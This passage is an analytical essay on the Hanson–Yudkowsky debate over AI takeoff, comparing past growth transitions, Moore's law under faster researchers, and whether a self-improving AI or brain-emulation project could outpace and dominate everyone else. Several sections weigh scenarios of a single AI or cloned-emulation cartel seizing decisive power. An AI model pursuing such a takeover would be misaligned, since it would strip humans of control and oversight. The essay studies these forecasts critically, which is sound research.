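In a comment under Hanson's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he was "perhaps a bit overinterpreted". He had not even thought of farming when he was listing major innovations. But he was willing to say how he would explain it, in five steps:

1. Evolution gives humans language, an understanding of cause and effect, and the ability to plan far ahead.
2. People discover that the seeds they sow will become food months later, and they tell their friends and children. This has no direct effect on how well they search for new ideas.
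3. In some places, badly nourished farmers replace well-fed hunter-gatherers and become a hundred times as numerous. Many more brains are now at work, though each may work slightly worse.
4. Better farming produces a surplus. Tax collectors take it, and it supports governments, cities and, above all, specialised professions.
5. People in the cities invent writing.

Yudkowsky later called farming a "watershed" in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, mostly because it led to specialists and writing. Writing comes last in this account, so he was not claiming that it caused farming, and the order fits the archaeological dates. But it raises a different problem for him, because the rise in population that Hanson counts as the farming transition was well under way before writing, and before cities could support many specialists. Much of one of the largest known speed-ups therefore happened during steps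 that, in Yudkowsky's view, hardly improved the search.

Hanson answered by quoting Yudkowsky, who had written that when a change such as sex or science reached the meta level, optimization entered a new epoch and "everything proceeds faster from there". Hanson asked why anyone should worry that a future change of this kind would cause a speed-up if Yudkowsky now denied that past ones had caused the speed-ups we can observe.

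Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in two posts that November. He first argued that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. After sex arrived, Yudkowsky would expect new adaptations to replace old ones faster when conditions changed, and organisms to maintain more complexity. Neither change has to increase the population, since the land can support fewer wolves if they hunt better but eat more. Fossils can also be misleading. Yudkowsky recalled some biologists arguing that the main animal groups differed only modestly when they first split apart in the Cambrian explosion. The split looks dramatic now because we know how different their descendants became.

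He then argued that changes to the search are rare, so most of the historical record reflects innovations that only made others possible. Changes that help only in the long run rarely survive natural selection, and in *Life’s Story Continues* he suggested that human societies similarly invest too little in better ways of finding things out, because the benefits take time, are uncertain, and mostly go to everybody rather than to whoever pays. He gave prediction markets, where people bet on future events, as an underfunded example.

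Finally, he denied that an innovation's impact depends only on how meta it is, since an ordinary one can open up many new designs. Growth could even become exponential without any change to the search process, if each discovery made the next one easier. His claim was closer to saying that if so much happened when optimizers barely improved themselves, much more should happen when an optimizer can improve itself.

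Hanson had partly misread Yudkowsky. In the June post, Yudkowsky did say that changes to the search make everything afterwards faster, so it was fair to look for speed-ups after sex, writing and science. But he did not say that ordinary innovations must have smaller effects, or that population is the right measure of progress, and he had already described discoveries speeding up later discoveries while the human brain stayed the same. Hanson himself added the strict ranking of search changes above ordinary innovations, and his test works much better against that ranking than against Yudkowsky's claim.

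The replies make the claim harder to test against history. Yudkowsky could explain almost any change in speed by how many good designs were within reach, and nobody can check such an explanation without measuring the available designs independently. He acknowledged that his theory had many parameters. He thought Hanson's series did not identify the underlying cause, but said he might have to abandon his own approach if Hanson had a simpler causal model that fitted the data.

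Parts of the theory are still testable. Researchers could compare how quickly sexual and asexual populations adapt, and Yudkowsky suggested a laboratory test of his guess about how population size affects the speed of evolution. But these experiments would test his account of natural selection, and a favourable result would be little evidence that an AI can keep improving itself. The historical argument for his forecast is also weaker, because his theory fits almost any sequence of speed-ups, so the historical record can only weakly support one forecast of the next.

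Hanson similarly complained that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his ideas to the historical record, he needed some other data to justify his confidence in them. Yudkowsky replied that the data he needed depended on how much he was trying to predict. Predicting a doubling time would require a close fit to the data, but predicting that there will be no rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian would not. This is a fair defense of the broad claim that a better designer should make faster progress. But Yudkowsky also considered it easy to answer whether self-improvement could take off gradually. That depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, and the answer is much less obvious than in the fossil example.

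By the end of this exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than Hanson's original test suggested. Hanson proposed that they agree that an innovation's "oomph" depends on much more than whether it is meta. He allowed that meta innovations may well be larger on average, and that the amount of new search space an innovation opens up also matters. Yudkowsky had said much the same about search space in the post Hanson was answering.

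Hanson and Yudkowsky also agreed about one limit on self-improvement. Hanson had warned that being able to change its own design would not give an AI the wisdom to make useful changes. Yudkowsky had already written that a weak AI would achieve nothing this way, any more than a chimpanzee would if told to rewrite its own brain. They still disagreed about what would happen once an AI could improve its own design, and none of the ten past events involved an optimizer that could do so.

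### The major evolutionary transitions

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published a list of eight major transitions in evolution. They looked for events in which smaller units that had reproduced separately joined into a larger unit that could only reproduce as a whole. The smaller units also divided the work, and the larger unit gained new ways to store and pass on information. The list predates this debate and was not meant to support either side.

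| Major transition | Place in the debate |
|---|---|
| Replicating molecules to groups of molecules in compartments | Close to Yudkowsky's account of cells |
| Separate replicators to chromosomes | On neither man's list |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme to DNA and proteins | Yudkowsky counts DNA |
| Simple cells to eukaryotes | Yudkowsky considered and dismissed it |
| Asexual to sexual populations | Yudkowsky's clearest change to the search |
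| Single cells to animals, plants and fungi | New designs but the same search, for Yudkowsky |
| Solitary animals to colonies in which some members don't reproduce | On neither man's list |
| Primate societies to human societies with language | Both men count it |

Four of the eight match changes that Yudkowsky counts, and only the last matches one of Hanson's. This is modest support for Yudkowsky's choice of events, partly because the two biologists' criteria included new ways of storing and passing on information, which is close to what he was looking for. The biologists also weren't measuring speed. Sex would be on their list whether or not evolution went faster afterwards, so the overlap is weak evidence that these changes caused speed-ups. The absence of farming and industry is also weak evidence against Hanson's choices, because the list is mainly about biology.

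Antikythera adds farming, cities and industry to the list of transitions. It says farming made people, plants and animals depend on one another, cities brought in far more specialised work, and industry made people depend on engines. The chapter also counts AI, because people and computers are again combining into something larger. It compares city dwellers, who could not survive alone, with the cells of a body. But the comparison is loose, because people who leave a city can still have children elsewhere, while most of an animal's cells cannot live or reproduce outside it. If the criteria are relaxed this far, farming and industry count as transitions again, and Yudkowsky's events lose much of their advantage.

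Human culture is the only event that both Hanson and Yudkowsky count, and it is also hard to date. Hanson starts human growth about two million years ago. Joseph Henrich argues, according to notes from Open Philanthropy, that humans pulled ahead of other species once they could store enough knowledge in their culture, and that this mattered more than their small genetic differences from other primates. His argument fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on accumulated ideas but gives less weight to the brain itself. Max Bennett, whom Antikythera cites, puts the decisive acceleration within the past several thousand years, when people had language and later writing. If Bennett is right, nearly all of the forager growth in Hanson's series happened before the cultural change that Yudkowsky thought so important.

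## What is measured, and whether the trend survives a change in its causes

Hanson and Yudkowsky chose different events largely because they were measuring different things. Hanson plotted world product against time, while Yudkowsky wanted to plot optimized products against optimization power rather than time.

Suppose a team needs 1,000 hours of thought to design a better pump, and then begins to think ten times as fast. The design still takes the same amount of thought, so the pump stays in the same place on Yudkowsky's graph, which has thought along the bottom, but on a graph with dates along the bottom it arrives in a tenth of the time.

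| | World product against time | Optimized product against optimization effort |
|---|---|---|
| Captures | How much people produce, and how fast that grows | How good the designs are, and how much searching they took |
| Misses | Better designs that don't raise output, and the causes of growth | How soon anyone builds and uses the designs |
| Evidence about the past | Rough estimates, mostly from population before about 1800 | No agreed scale and no historical series |

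Hanson has a clear advantage in the last row. His oldest figures are poor, but other people can dispute them and replace them with better ones, whereas Yudkowsky gives no comparable figures to correct.

### Farming and the first cells in both units

Hanson measures growth rates, and by that measure farming is one of the largest events on record, with growth about 246 times faster on his preferred curve. Yudkowsky looks for changes in the optimization process itself. In those terms, until surplus food could support specialists, farming mostly added brains of the old design, eventually about a hundred times as many.

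How much faster the search became depends on how its speed scales with population. If ideas accumulate in proportion to the number of people, as Kremer assumed, growth from four million people to 400 million made the search a hundred times faster. If speed rises only with the logarithm of the population, as Yudkowsky guessed for natural selection, the same growth made it only about 30% faster. Yudkowsky did not claim that the logarithm applies to human ideas, and he warned that it describes only one way evolution can work. The range between the two estimates is enormous, and the historical record does little to narrow it.

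The second case is Yudkowsky's thought experiment about early life, in which a few dozen modern cells replace several tons of the first replicators. If thirty bacteria, each weighing a trillionth of a gram, replace three metric tons of replicators, the total mass of life falls by a factor of about 10^17. The bacteria must double about 56 times to restore that mass, rather more than the "handful of easy doublings" Yudkowsky mentioned. This takes eight weeks at one doubling a day, while the replacement skips billions of years of evolution.

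This is a good argument against judging life's designs by its total mass. It is a weaker argument against Hanson, because he identifies transitions by growth rates, not totals. Modern bacteria would presumably multiply much faster than the first replicators, so a graph of total mass would soon show a speed-up. But once the bacteria had filled every place they could live, the total would level off, and it would hardly change if one of their descendants was a roundworm with 302 neurons.

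### Why better wolves can mean fewer wolves

In *Observing Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky gave a similar example with animals. A new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy each day. It replaces the old kind because the extra food is worth more than the extra effort. But if the supply of prey is fixed, land that fed 100 wolves of the old kind feeds only about 91 of the new, so the population falls even though the design has improved.

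He thought human history had similar cases. Better weapons might reduce the number of people the land can support, although he considered it more likely that they had no effect. He also recalled a talk in which either Warren Buffett or Charles Munger complained about industries where a company spends millions to cut its costs by 30%, its competitors do the same, and the customers get all the benefit. The second case is a problem for anyone who measures progress by profits, but not much of one for Hanson. Modern estimates of output adjust for prices, so cheaper cloth, for example, counts as more output.

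The wolf problem applies to most of Hanson's series, because his early figures are mostly population counts. A discovery that didn't help feed people barely affected those counts. Euclid's geometry, for example, hardly registered in them, though it later proved useful.

Progress in designs is no easier to measure. Before the 1960s many biologists assumed that evolution progressed and that people were at the top. Yudkowsky drew on George Williams, whose *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) challenged the usual measures of progress. If the measure is complexity, it is unclear at what stage of life to take it. A frog needs instructions for a tadpole as well as an adult, so it might count as more advanced than a mammal. The liver fluke, though called simple, has even more stages. It swims, burrows into a snail, reproduces there in several different forms, leaves, waits on a blade of grass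 and matures inside a sheep. How recently a kind of animal evolved is no better guide, since Williams reported that fishery biologists feared ancient kinds of fish such as lampreys and garpikes because they competed so well.

Yudkowsky used these doubts to explain why he had not derived a neat prediction about fossils. But they also count against his own graph, because if nobody can rank a frog, a fluke and a sheep, he can't mark "optimized product" along an axis for the history of life.

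His narrower measures, such as how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one, avoid this ranking. Still, he would not say whether sex should have led to more species, because sex speeds up adaptation but also keeps genes mixing within a population.

Hanson's demand for data is therefore fair for any claim about how much faster the search became at a particular date. The pump example needs no historical scale, because it shows only that calendar time is a poor measure of the designers' work if they speed up.

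### Moore's law with faster engineers

In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky applied this point to Moore's law. He distrusted anyone who projected a trend past a change in its cause without describing that cause. He had no objection to short projections, and would not have bet against extending Moore's law to 2015, since the same kind of engineers would still be doing the work. But he objected to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's graphs, which continued well past the point where $1,000 buys a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky thought that much better minds should be designing the chips by then, and he saw no reason for them to progress at the same pace as human engineers.

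He made the argument more exact in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) by comparing two versions of Moore's law. In one, computing speed grows exponentially with calendar time, and in the other, with the time that researchers spend thinking, experimenting and building. Human researchers have always thought at about the same speed, so a calendar year has always contained about a year of research, and every past observation fits both versions equally well.

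Let s be computing speed, t calendar time and y research time. Leaving out constants, the two versions are

s = e^t and s = e^y

For human researchers y = t, and the curves are identical. Now suppose that the researchers are emulations running on the chips they design, so that research time passes at the rate s. The second version becomes

dy/dt = e^y, with the solution y = −ln(C − t)

where C is a constant. Research time becomes infinite when t reaches C. If the first doubling takes 18 months, the second takes nine and the third four and a half, and the whole series adds up to three years. The first version still predicts a doubling every 18 months.

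Yudkowsky called the infinite computing scenario unrealistic. His method also works for research that goes badly. An obstacle that would delay chip designers for ten years at human speed would delay them for under four days if they ran a thousand times faster. The result depends on the shape of the research curve, which we cannot infer from the change in the designers' speed.

It also matters how much of the work the faster researchers can speed up. Suppose chips double every two years, and then all the thinking goes a million times faster while some of the physical work, such as growing crystals or running machines, takes as long as before.

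| Share of the two years that nobody can hurry | New doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | About a minute | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.1% | About 18 hours | 1,000 times |
| 1% | About a week | 100 times |
| 10% | About ten weeks | 10 times |
| 50% | One year | 2 times |

With a tenth of the work fixed, even infinitely fast thinking could not shorten the doubling time below ten weeks. Hanson's usual range for the speed-ups in past transitions was 60 to 250 times. For infinitely fast thinking alone to speed up chip progress by that much, the fixed share would have to be between about 0.4% and 1.7%. A causal argument that the old trend will break can therefore imply a smaller speed-up than Hanson got by extrapolating.

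Yudkowsky knew about this limit. He imagined researchers with robots whose sensors and arms improved as fast as the chips, and wrote that if these became the bottleneck, their progress would set the pace. Elsewhere he expected an advanced AI to have molecular factories. This prediction about manufacturing may be right, but it does not follow from the speed of thought.

Readers also objected that the cause of Moore's law had been changing all along. Engineers already used each generation of computers to design the next, and one commenter argued that nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky guessed that going back to such hardware would lengthen each doubling only from 18 months to about 19, because Intel could link many old machines together, but he noted that he did not work there and invited correction from anyone who did. If the commenters were right, an hour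 of research in 2008 included more machine work than an hour in 1970, so hours of human thought are not quite the right axis either.

In *Underconstrained Abstractions* (2008), Yudkowsky noted that the same record might instead reflect exponentially rising spending on research and factories, with diminishing returns. If so, faster engineers would help only to the extent that they made research and factories cheaper or persuaded people to pay for more of them.

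He also looked for a past case in which a trend and an argument about its causes gave opposite predictions, to see which had done better, but could not think of one. It is very hard to believe that engineers who think a million times faster would not make faster progress. But neither method has a record of successfully predicting the size of the improvement in similar cases.

### Hanson's hammer

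Hanson answered in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008) that Yudkowsky had offered a false choice between superficial comparisons and deep causes. His comparison of a hammer with a mask came from a longer list of questions about hammers, each of which depends on different features. To calculate how hard a hammer hits, we need its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil. To decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm, we need only know that it is long and conducts electricity. To predict who will be using it next week, we need to know who owns it.

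He likewise wanted to compare AI with past transitions by the features that economists had found to affect growth, however much the events differed in other ways.

In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that somebody has to choose the features, and that people choose them by thinking about causes. Hanson had written that a hammer's volume and mass determine how hard it is to carry in a tool kit. But shape matters too, since a thin pin ten feet long has very little volume and is still hard to pack. Readers accept this correction immediately, without having studied many tool kits, because they can picture trying to pack the pin.

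Yudkowsky also pointed out that Hanson's examples all involved examining the hammer directly. None involved predicting something about the hammer by grouping it with other objects, the way Hanson had grouped AI with farming and industry. If Hanson had a causal reason to group them, Yudkowsky wanted to hear it.

Yudkowsky's example of causal reasoning was the death of Socrates. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because it contains coniine, which interferes with the signals from nerves to muscles. The second prediction would work even for the first person ever to drink hemlock. A reader complained that this made one side sound like a five-year-old and the other like a graduate. A more serious problem is that a chemist can make the second prediction only after observing the behavior of many other molecules. Nobody had comparable knowledge of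 the parts of a self-improving AI, and Yudkowsky's confidence came from much more general ideas about search.

Hanson gave a reason for the comparison in the comments. As he understood it, Yudkowsky was predicting that stronger feedback from growth to further growth would cause a sudden speed-up in a mostly self-contained system whose abilities depend mainly on its knowledge. Economists already had tools for thinking about this kind of system. This reason is a claim about causes, and it justifies the comparison much better than the fact that growth sped up on each occasion. It supports using growth theory to study a self-improving AI, but not the particular speed-up of 60 to 250 times, which Hanson got from his own series of modes and not from an established economic theory.

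Another commenter observed that "optimization process" was as broad a category as Hanson's "singularity". Yudkowsky's term covers a tidal pool, a beaver's evolution and a team of engineers, so his question about where categories come from is worth asking about it too.

### Testing ideas on familiar cases

In *Test Near, Apply Far* (3 December 2008), Hanson turned his complaint into a general rule that we should first test a new theory where we have plenty of evidence, because new theories are very easy to invent. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets could forecast the distant future. He told them yes, but that it was better to test the markets on many short-term questions, where other methods make competing forecasts and the answers arrive soon. Similarly, an astronomer who explains empty regions of space with a new kind of matter should ask where we could find or make some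 of it nearby.

Yudkowsky asked which ideas someone could have tested before human intelligence appeared and then used to predict what it would do. Hanson conceded that observers at that time might not have had enough evidence to predict this well, depending on what else they had seen. The concession matters because the rule would sometimes leave people unprepared for an event as large as the one in dispute. But it doesn't show that untested theories would have helped those observers. Most theories they might have invented would have been wrong, and they would have had no way to pick out the good one.

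Yudkowsky replied more fully in *Underconstrained Abstractions*. He agreed that it is good to use ideas people can check against history, but denied that passing the check proves very much, since several ideas can fit the same data. His example came from economic models in which new ideas are combinations of old ones. If people combine ideas three at a time, N old ideas give

N! / (3! × (N − 3)!)

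possible new ones. A hundred ideas give 161,700 combinations, and a thousand give about 166 million. There are soon far more combinations than anyone can explore, so the model's growth rate depends on the number of explorers. But any other formula that produced more ideas than people could explore would fit just as well. A good fit supports the claim that ideas are plentiful. It is hardly any evidence that people invent things by combining ideas in threes.

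Yudkowsky made the same point about forecasting using the example of Hans Moravec, a roboticist who estimated the computing power of the human brain in 1988 and used Moore's law to predict when machines would match it. By Yudkowsky's account, Moravec expected AI by about 2008 and underestimated that year's supercomputers. The hardware trend held, but Moravec had wrongly assumed that enough computing power would bring AI with it.

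Hanson asked what followed from this. He said he had never claimed that economic models were proven, only that they were better tested than theories Yudkowsky had built by himself. As an example of the approach he favoured, he cited a 1998 model in which he had used one of the simplest standard growth theories to study an economy with machine workers. Yudkowsky read it and objected that it made labour cheaper but left out workers who think faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add to a standard model before it stopped being standard.

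Hanson replied that economists usually start with a single quantity of labour that combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and their speed. Yudkowsky thought this hid the most important difference, which is between having more workers and having faster ones. A hundred times as many researchers will not finish in one year what the original group would do in a hundred, because much of the work has to happen in order. Researchers running on computers a hundred times faster could, if everything else they need speeds up too. They could also choose to run more copies at the old speed, so he argued that the effect must be at least as large as speeding up time a hundredfold.

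Hanson replied that it would be reasonable to build a model in which research responds differently to the speed of the workers, so the two nearly agreed on this question. An economist can add speed to a growth model without giving up the tested parts, and Yudkowsky's point about order is familiar to anyone who has managed a software project. Such a model would also need to include the physical work in the earlier table.

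In his undated essay *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson wrote that his main criticism of discussions about AI risk was their use of unvetted abstractions. He suggested trying ideas on examples, looking for other patterns in the same examples, and checking whether related ideas lead to the same conclusions. He also recommended listening to older scholars who have worked in many fields. A commenter replied that such people had dominated medicine before the twentieth century and physics before the seventeenth, and had got most of it wrong. The tests are more useful than the advice about whom to trust, and they apply to growth modes as much as to optimization processes.

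### A reactor and the Lucas critique

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses Fermi's reactor to show how an accurate record can mislead. Each time the team pulled the control rod out another six inches, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Anyone who had only watched the instruments would have expected the same from the next pull. Fermi then asked for another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the number of neutrons would keep rising.

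The two-minute doubling was slow enough to control only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had alone caused an average of 1.0006 further splits per split, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. A 0.6% increase in the average number of further splits would have made the doubling 1,200 times faster.

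Fermi's pile is a good example of a trend that fails when its cause changes. It also supports Hanson's rule, because Fermi's group had measured how neutrons behaved in smaller piles before building this one. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody understood minds nearly as well as the group understood neutrons.

The 2013 report also contrasted the outside view with the Lucas critique, an argument from economics. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned governments against relying on past statistical relationships to predict the effects of a new policy, because people may change their behaviour in response. For example, inflation and low unemployment had often gone together, so a government might try to keep unemployment low by accepting permanently higher inflation. But once workers and companies expect the inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. Lucas wanted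 economists to model the decisions that produce such relationships.

Economists call the assumptions about those decisions microfoundations. Yudkowsky wanted microfoundations for AI too, so his report studied the gains from larger or faster minds instead of looking for historical events like an intelligence explosion. This partly answers Hanson's complaint about home-made theories, since economists had been using and debating the Lucas critique for decades.

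The critique explains why an old relationship may fail but does not supply the new one. It also applies to Yudkowsky's preferred graph. Even if somebody had measured exactly how much designs improve with each extra unit of human research, an AI that searches differently might get more or less out of the same effort, so this relationship might not carry over either. Yudkowsky said something close to this in 2008, when he warned that a self-redesigning AI would be "a different sort of beast" from Earth's history with its graph folded back on itself.

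### From better designs to more output

Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's unit has a good reason not to apply the doubling times of human research to much faster researchers. But to make a forecast in months or years, they still have to estimate how quickly the AI's effort will grow, what each unit of effort will yield, and how long it takes to build things.

Hanson also needs a causal claim, and he has one for part of his forecast. He argues, in a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, that most innovations are tiny compared with the world economy. That supports expecting steady growth within a mode, because many small innovations average out. It is a poor guide to the jump between modes, which on his account begins with one of the rare innovations that doesn't average out. It would apply to a single AI project only if the project's own improvements were small and numerous.

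One of the two quantities can also rise a great deal while the other barely moves. If a company made ten million copies of one competent emulated worker, world product would rise enormously as the copies found work. The search would gain ten million brains of an existing design, but it might not go much faster if adding brains helps as little as Yudkowsky suspected. If an AI instead designed a molecular factory in an afternoon, the search would be far ahead of anything people had done, but world product would stay the same until someone built the factory.

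## Whether one group captures the gains of a transition

Who will own the output or designs that a transition produces is a separate question from what those will be. Hanson expected transition inequality, or how much the people who start a transition gain compared with everyone else, to be moderate next time. Yudkowsky thought a single self-improving AI might leave everyone else behind. Both could cite winners of past transitions who seemed to support their view.

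### What first movers gained in the past

Yudkowsky cited the first replicator and the human line as cases where one group captured the gains. All known life seems to descend from one early form, and chimpanzees gained nothing from human language or science. In a comment that he and Hanson reprint, Yudkowsky wrote of two past occasions when "a world takeover successfully occurred", and added that he was not thinking of farming or industry.

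In *History of Transition Inequality*, a June 2008 blog post, Hanson looked at how far the descendants of those who started each transition, including farming and industry, had replaced everyone else.

| Transition | What the first movers gained, on Hanson's estimates |
|---|---|
| Multicellular organisms | One lineage, probably tiny at first, came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth, if not its mass |
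| Humans | At times, a few thousand people at most were the ancestors of everyone now alive, and later migrants from Africa almost completely replaced earlier ones |
| Farming | In Europe, Africa and Bali, about 20% to 50% of the later population came from invading farmers, and the rest from locals who learned to farm |
| Industry | Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and probably no more than half of people today descend from them |

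He concluded that the advantage had shrunk with each transition, and put Western Europe's gain at less than 2.5 times. Dividing a 50% share of today's population by 18% gives about 2.8, but the trend is the same.

Hanson's choice to count descendants matters more, because that measure would miss the inequality if invaders ruled the locals who had learned to farm from them. He acknowledged that Western Europe had gained more in output than in descendants, and a reader objected that the inequality worth worrying about is in power. By 1914, European states and their former colonies held most of the world's land. Power should be more relevant than ancestry to anyone afraid of losing control to an AI, and by that measure the industrial transition looks much less equal.

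### Why leads may have shrunk

Hanson suggested three causes the next day in *Outside View of Singularity*. One is that the economy doubles in fewer generations than it used to. If a generation is 25 years, the forager economy took about 9,000 generations to double and the farming economy about 36, while the industrial economy doubles in less than one. A family line with a small advantage can replace its neighbours in 9,000 generations but hardly in one. Hanson warned that this cause depends heavily on the length of a generation, and it would probably work the other way for machines. If copying an emulation takes an hour, a month contains about 700 generations.

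He had more confidence in the other two causes, better communication and wider trade. Protohumans could not pass a better brain to chimpanzees, so the improvement spread only as humans did, but farmers could teach their neighbours to farm. Trade also makes it harder for one group to displace another, because each needs what the other produces. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, which was closely tied to it. Western Europe as a whole gained more relative to outsiders.

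A reader replied that farming and steam engines are easy to copy once people have seen them, whereas the owner of an AI can keep its code on a private server and let outsiders see only what it produces.

In November Hanson turned these ideas into a general list, "Friendliness Factors". He imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone and asked what would put the best one far ahead. The table lists most of his answers.

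| The leader's margin tends to grow if | The leader's margin tends to shrink if |
|---|---|
| Competitors have very unequal resources | Competitors can learn about one another's work |
| Past wins make future wins easier | They share standards and design features |
| Someone can seize a valuable resource cheaply and defend it | They buy inputs from one another |
| A few crucial choices decide quality | Many small choices decide quality |
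| Competitors work longer, or spend more, before anyone compares the results | Each can adapt to a different part of the market |
| Laws prevent them from sharing | Antitrust rules stop anyone from winning too much |

With more competitors, the leader tends to be further above the average but less far ahead of the nearest rival. If results follow a bell curve, the best of two competitors beats the other by 1.1 standard deviations on average. The best of a hundred is 2.5 standard deviations above the average but beats the runner-up by only about 0.4.

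Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. He thought competitors with very different designs would vary more, and that those who shared values would be more willing to share information. He also argued that an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers could defend them against other AIs. His most important addition was recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. Unlike a better lawnmower, a better AI might help design its successor. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity, and did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

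Yudkowsky also doubted that AIs could learn much from one another. In his 3 December post, "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", he argued that even two AIs with the same code would form different internal concepts after seeing the same apple. They would need a specially designed language to trade what they had learned, and if their designs differed, it would be easier for each to relearn from the raw data. He saw no market in 2008 for learned content that a programmer could buy and plug into a new system. Improvements would therefore mostly stay inside the AI that made them. Biological humans would be worst off because they could not install any of them.

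Hanson asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach other AIs or emulations, and why even an unfriendly AI would use them for war rather than trade. Difficulty in trading could partly explain why the discoveries would not spread, but whether the AI would choose war depends on its goals and on whether it can get more by force than by trade.

### A team that built tools to improve its tools

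Hanson's imaginary company UberTool relied on loops of improvement, in which tool A helps people improve tool B, B helps them improve C, and C helps them improve A. He thought that short, strong loops could bring bursts of progress, but that these usually ran out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had noticeably changed world growth.

The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart then led a skilled team that spent years doing this. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Despite this strong start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

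Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed any crucial insight. He doubted that seeing modern software in 1962 would have made much difference, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that the team's tools had improved only a small part of the work. He agreed with Engelbart that cutting and pasting text is better than using a typewriter. But if Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into struggling with the typewriter, the 20% improvement he expected would be only 2%, because the tools could not help with the thinking. They also could not make an average user as capable as Engelbart.

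The team also got most of its progress from outside. If a group makes only 1% of the advances it uses, making the group 50% more productive speeds up its progress by only half a percent. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile in which only 1% of the uranium can take part in the chain reaction. Such a company can sell its tools or keep them as a small private advantage, but it cannot progress much faster than the thousands of outside engineers it depends on. He thought an UberTool that was itself a mind would be different if it could take over more and more of those engineers' work.

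The two explanations are compatible. Hanson was right that Engelbart's team needed a large outside community, and Yudkowsky was right that the team's tools did not replace that community. The case therefore provides little evidence about a machine that could replace it. Hanson's point about users may still apply to such a machine, because some small improvements come only from seeing how a product fails when other people use it, and a secret project has few users to observe. Yudkowsky admitted that he based his reading of Engelbart's intentions largely on a single paper.

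### Emulations: a year's lead or a cartel

Hanson described the case he understood best, brain emulation, in "Emulations Go Foom", published on 22 November 2008. In his scenario, dozens of groups try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most run out of money within a decade. One produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative, and the news attracts enormous investment. Hanson could not imagine many different ways of emulating a brain, so he thought rivals could copy the successful approach without starting over. He found it hard to see how the leader could be "much more than a year ahead".

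The leader then has to cut the cost of emulations. Hanson expected a few large savings at first, followed by thousands of small ones. Someone would start selling emulations once they cost much less than the wages of a profession whose members were willing to be scanned. Regulators might take months or years to approve them, and employers would need time to reorganise. The winning firm might make trillions of dollars, and its country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but self-interest would restrain both. Hanson still expected much more inequality than computers had brought.

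Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the blog, thought Hanson had overlooked how copying affects loyalty. The leading project could scan a few experts who shared its aims and make millions of copies of them. Ordinary cartels fail because their members cheat, but these copies would start with identical goals. The project could test their loyalty, watch for drift, and restore old copies from storage. It could also run many copies at high speed to improve emulation further, at a lower cost than hiring people.

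He expressed the advantage with a simple equation:

new research per year = hardware × emulated researchers per unit of hardware

A project that runs one emulated researcher on each of its 1,000 units of hardware gains 1,000 researcher-years a year. If their work makes emulations ten times more efficient, the same hardware yields 10,000 researcher-years a year. A government could add far more hardware by seizing the country's server farms. How far this process would go depends on how much research each improvement takes.

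Hanson replied that Shulman's argument rested on a basic economic confusion, because wealth does not necessarily make a company better at finding more. Yudkowsky objected that whoever had the cheapest emulations would also get the cheapest research. Hanson answered that this ignored opportunity cost, since a company that uses its own emulations gives up the rent others would pay for them. Yudkowsky responded that the leader still gets researchers at wholesale prices while its rivals pay retail. James Miller, another guest, thought a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow the money to catch up.

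Hanson's objection holds if the leader rents emulations to everyone. If it refuses, its rivals cannot hire them at any price, and the leader gives up revenue to gain time. A company seeking profit in the next year might not want that trade, but a government seeking military control might. Shulman did not believe a government that understood the technology would leave it in private hands. He pointed out that companies keep technical secrets for months, while armies sometimes keep them for much longer.

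Hanson also doubted that copies would stay united, since twins fight and people with the same ideology split into factions. He accused his critics of assuming that everyone would expect total war and so bring it about, even though wars had become rarer. Shulman wanted inspections and treaties to prevent an arms race, and thought states with little to gain from peace would be less peaceful.

In another post, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", Shulman used Hanson's peaceful scenario to argue against him. In his example, millions of copies of a programmer, Alice, specialise in one programming language. A new language replaces it, copies of Bob do the new work more cheaply, and the Alices can no longer pay for the computers they run on. The owners of capital may lose everything if the Alices resist, but if the Alices submit quietly to deletion, emulations must be obedient enough for somebody to use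 them to take over the world.

This is a good challenge to Hanson's assumption that ordinary property rights would survive, but it presents too stark a choice. People who would not help a conspiracy often obey courts and police, and many separate groups help enforce the law. The Alices might accept eviction in a world of competing owners but refuse to fight for any one owner.

### What a year's lead is worth

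If two groups start at the same size and one begins to double earlier, its eventual advantage is

advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time)

The formula assumes that the other group doesn't grow at all until the lead is over and then grows at the same rate.

| Lead | Doubling every 15 years | Every year | Every month | Every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | 2 times | About 4,000 times | About 70 million times |
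| One month | 0.4% | 6% | 2 times | 4.5 times |
| One week | 0.1% | 1.3% | 17% | 1.4 times |

A competitor's one-year lead poses little threat when the economy doubles every 15 years, as the industrial economy has recently, but it amounts to twelve doublings when the economy doubles every month.

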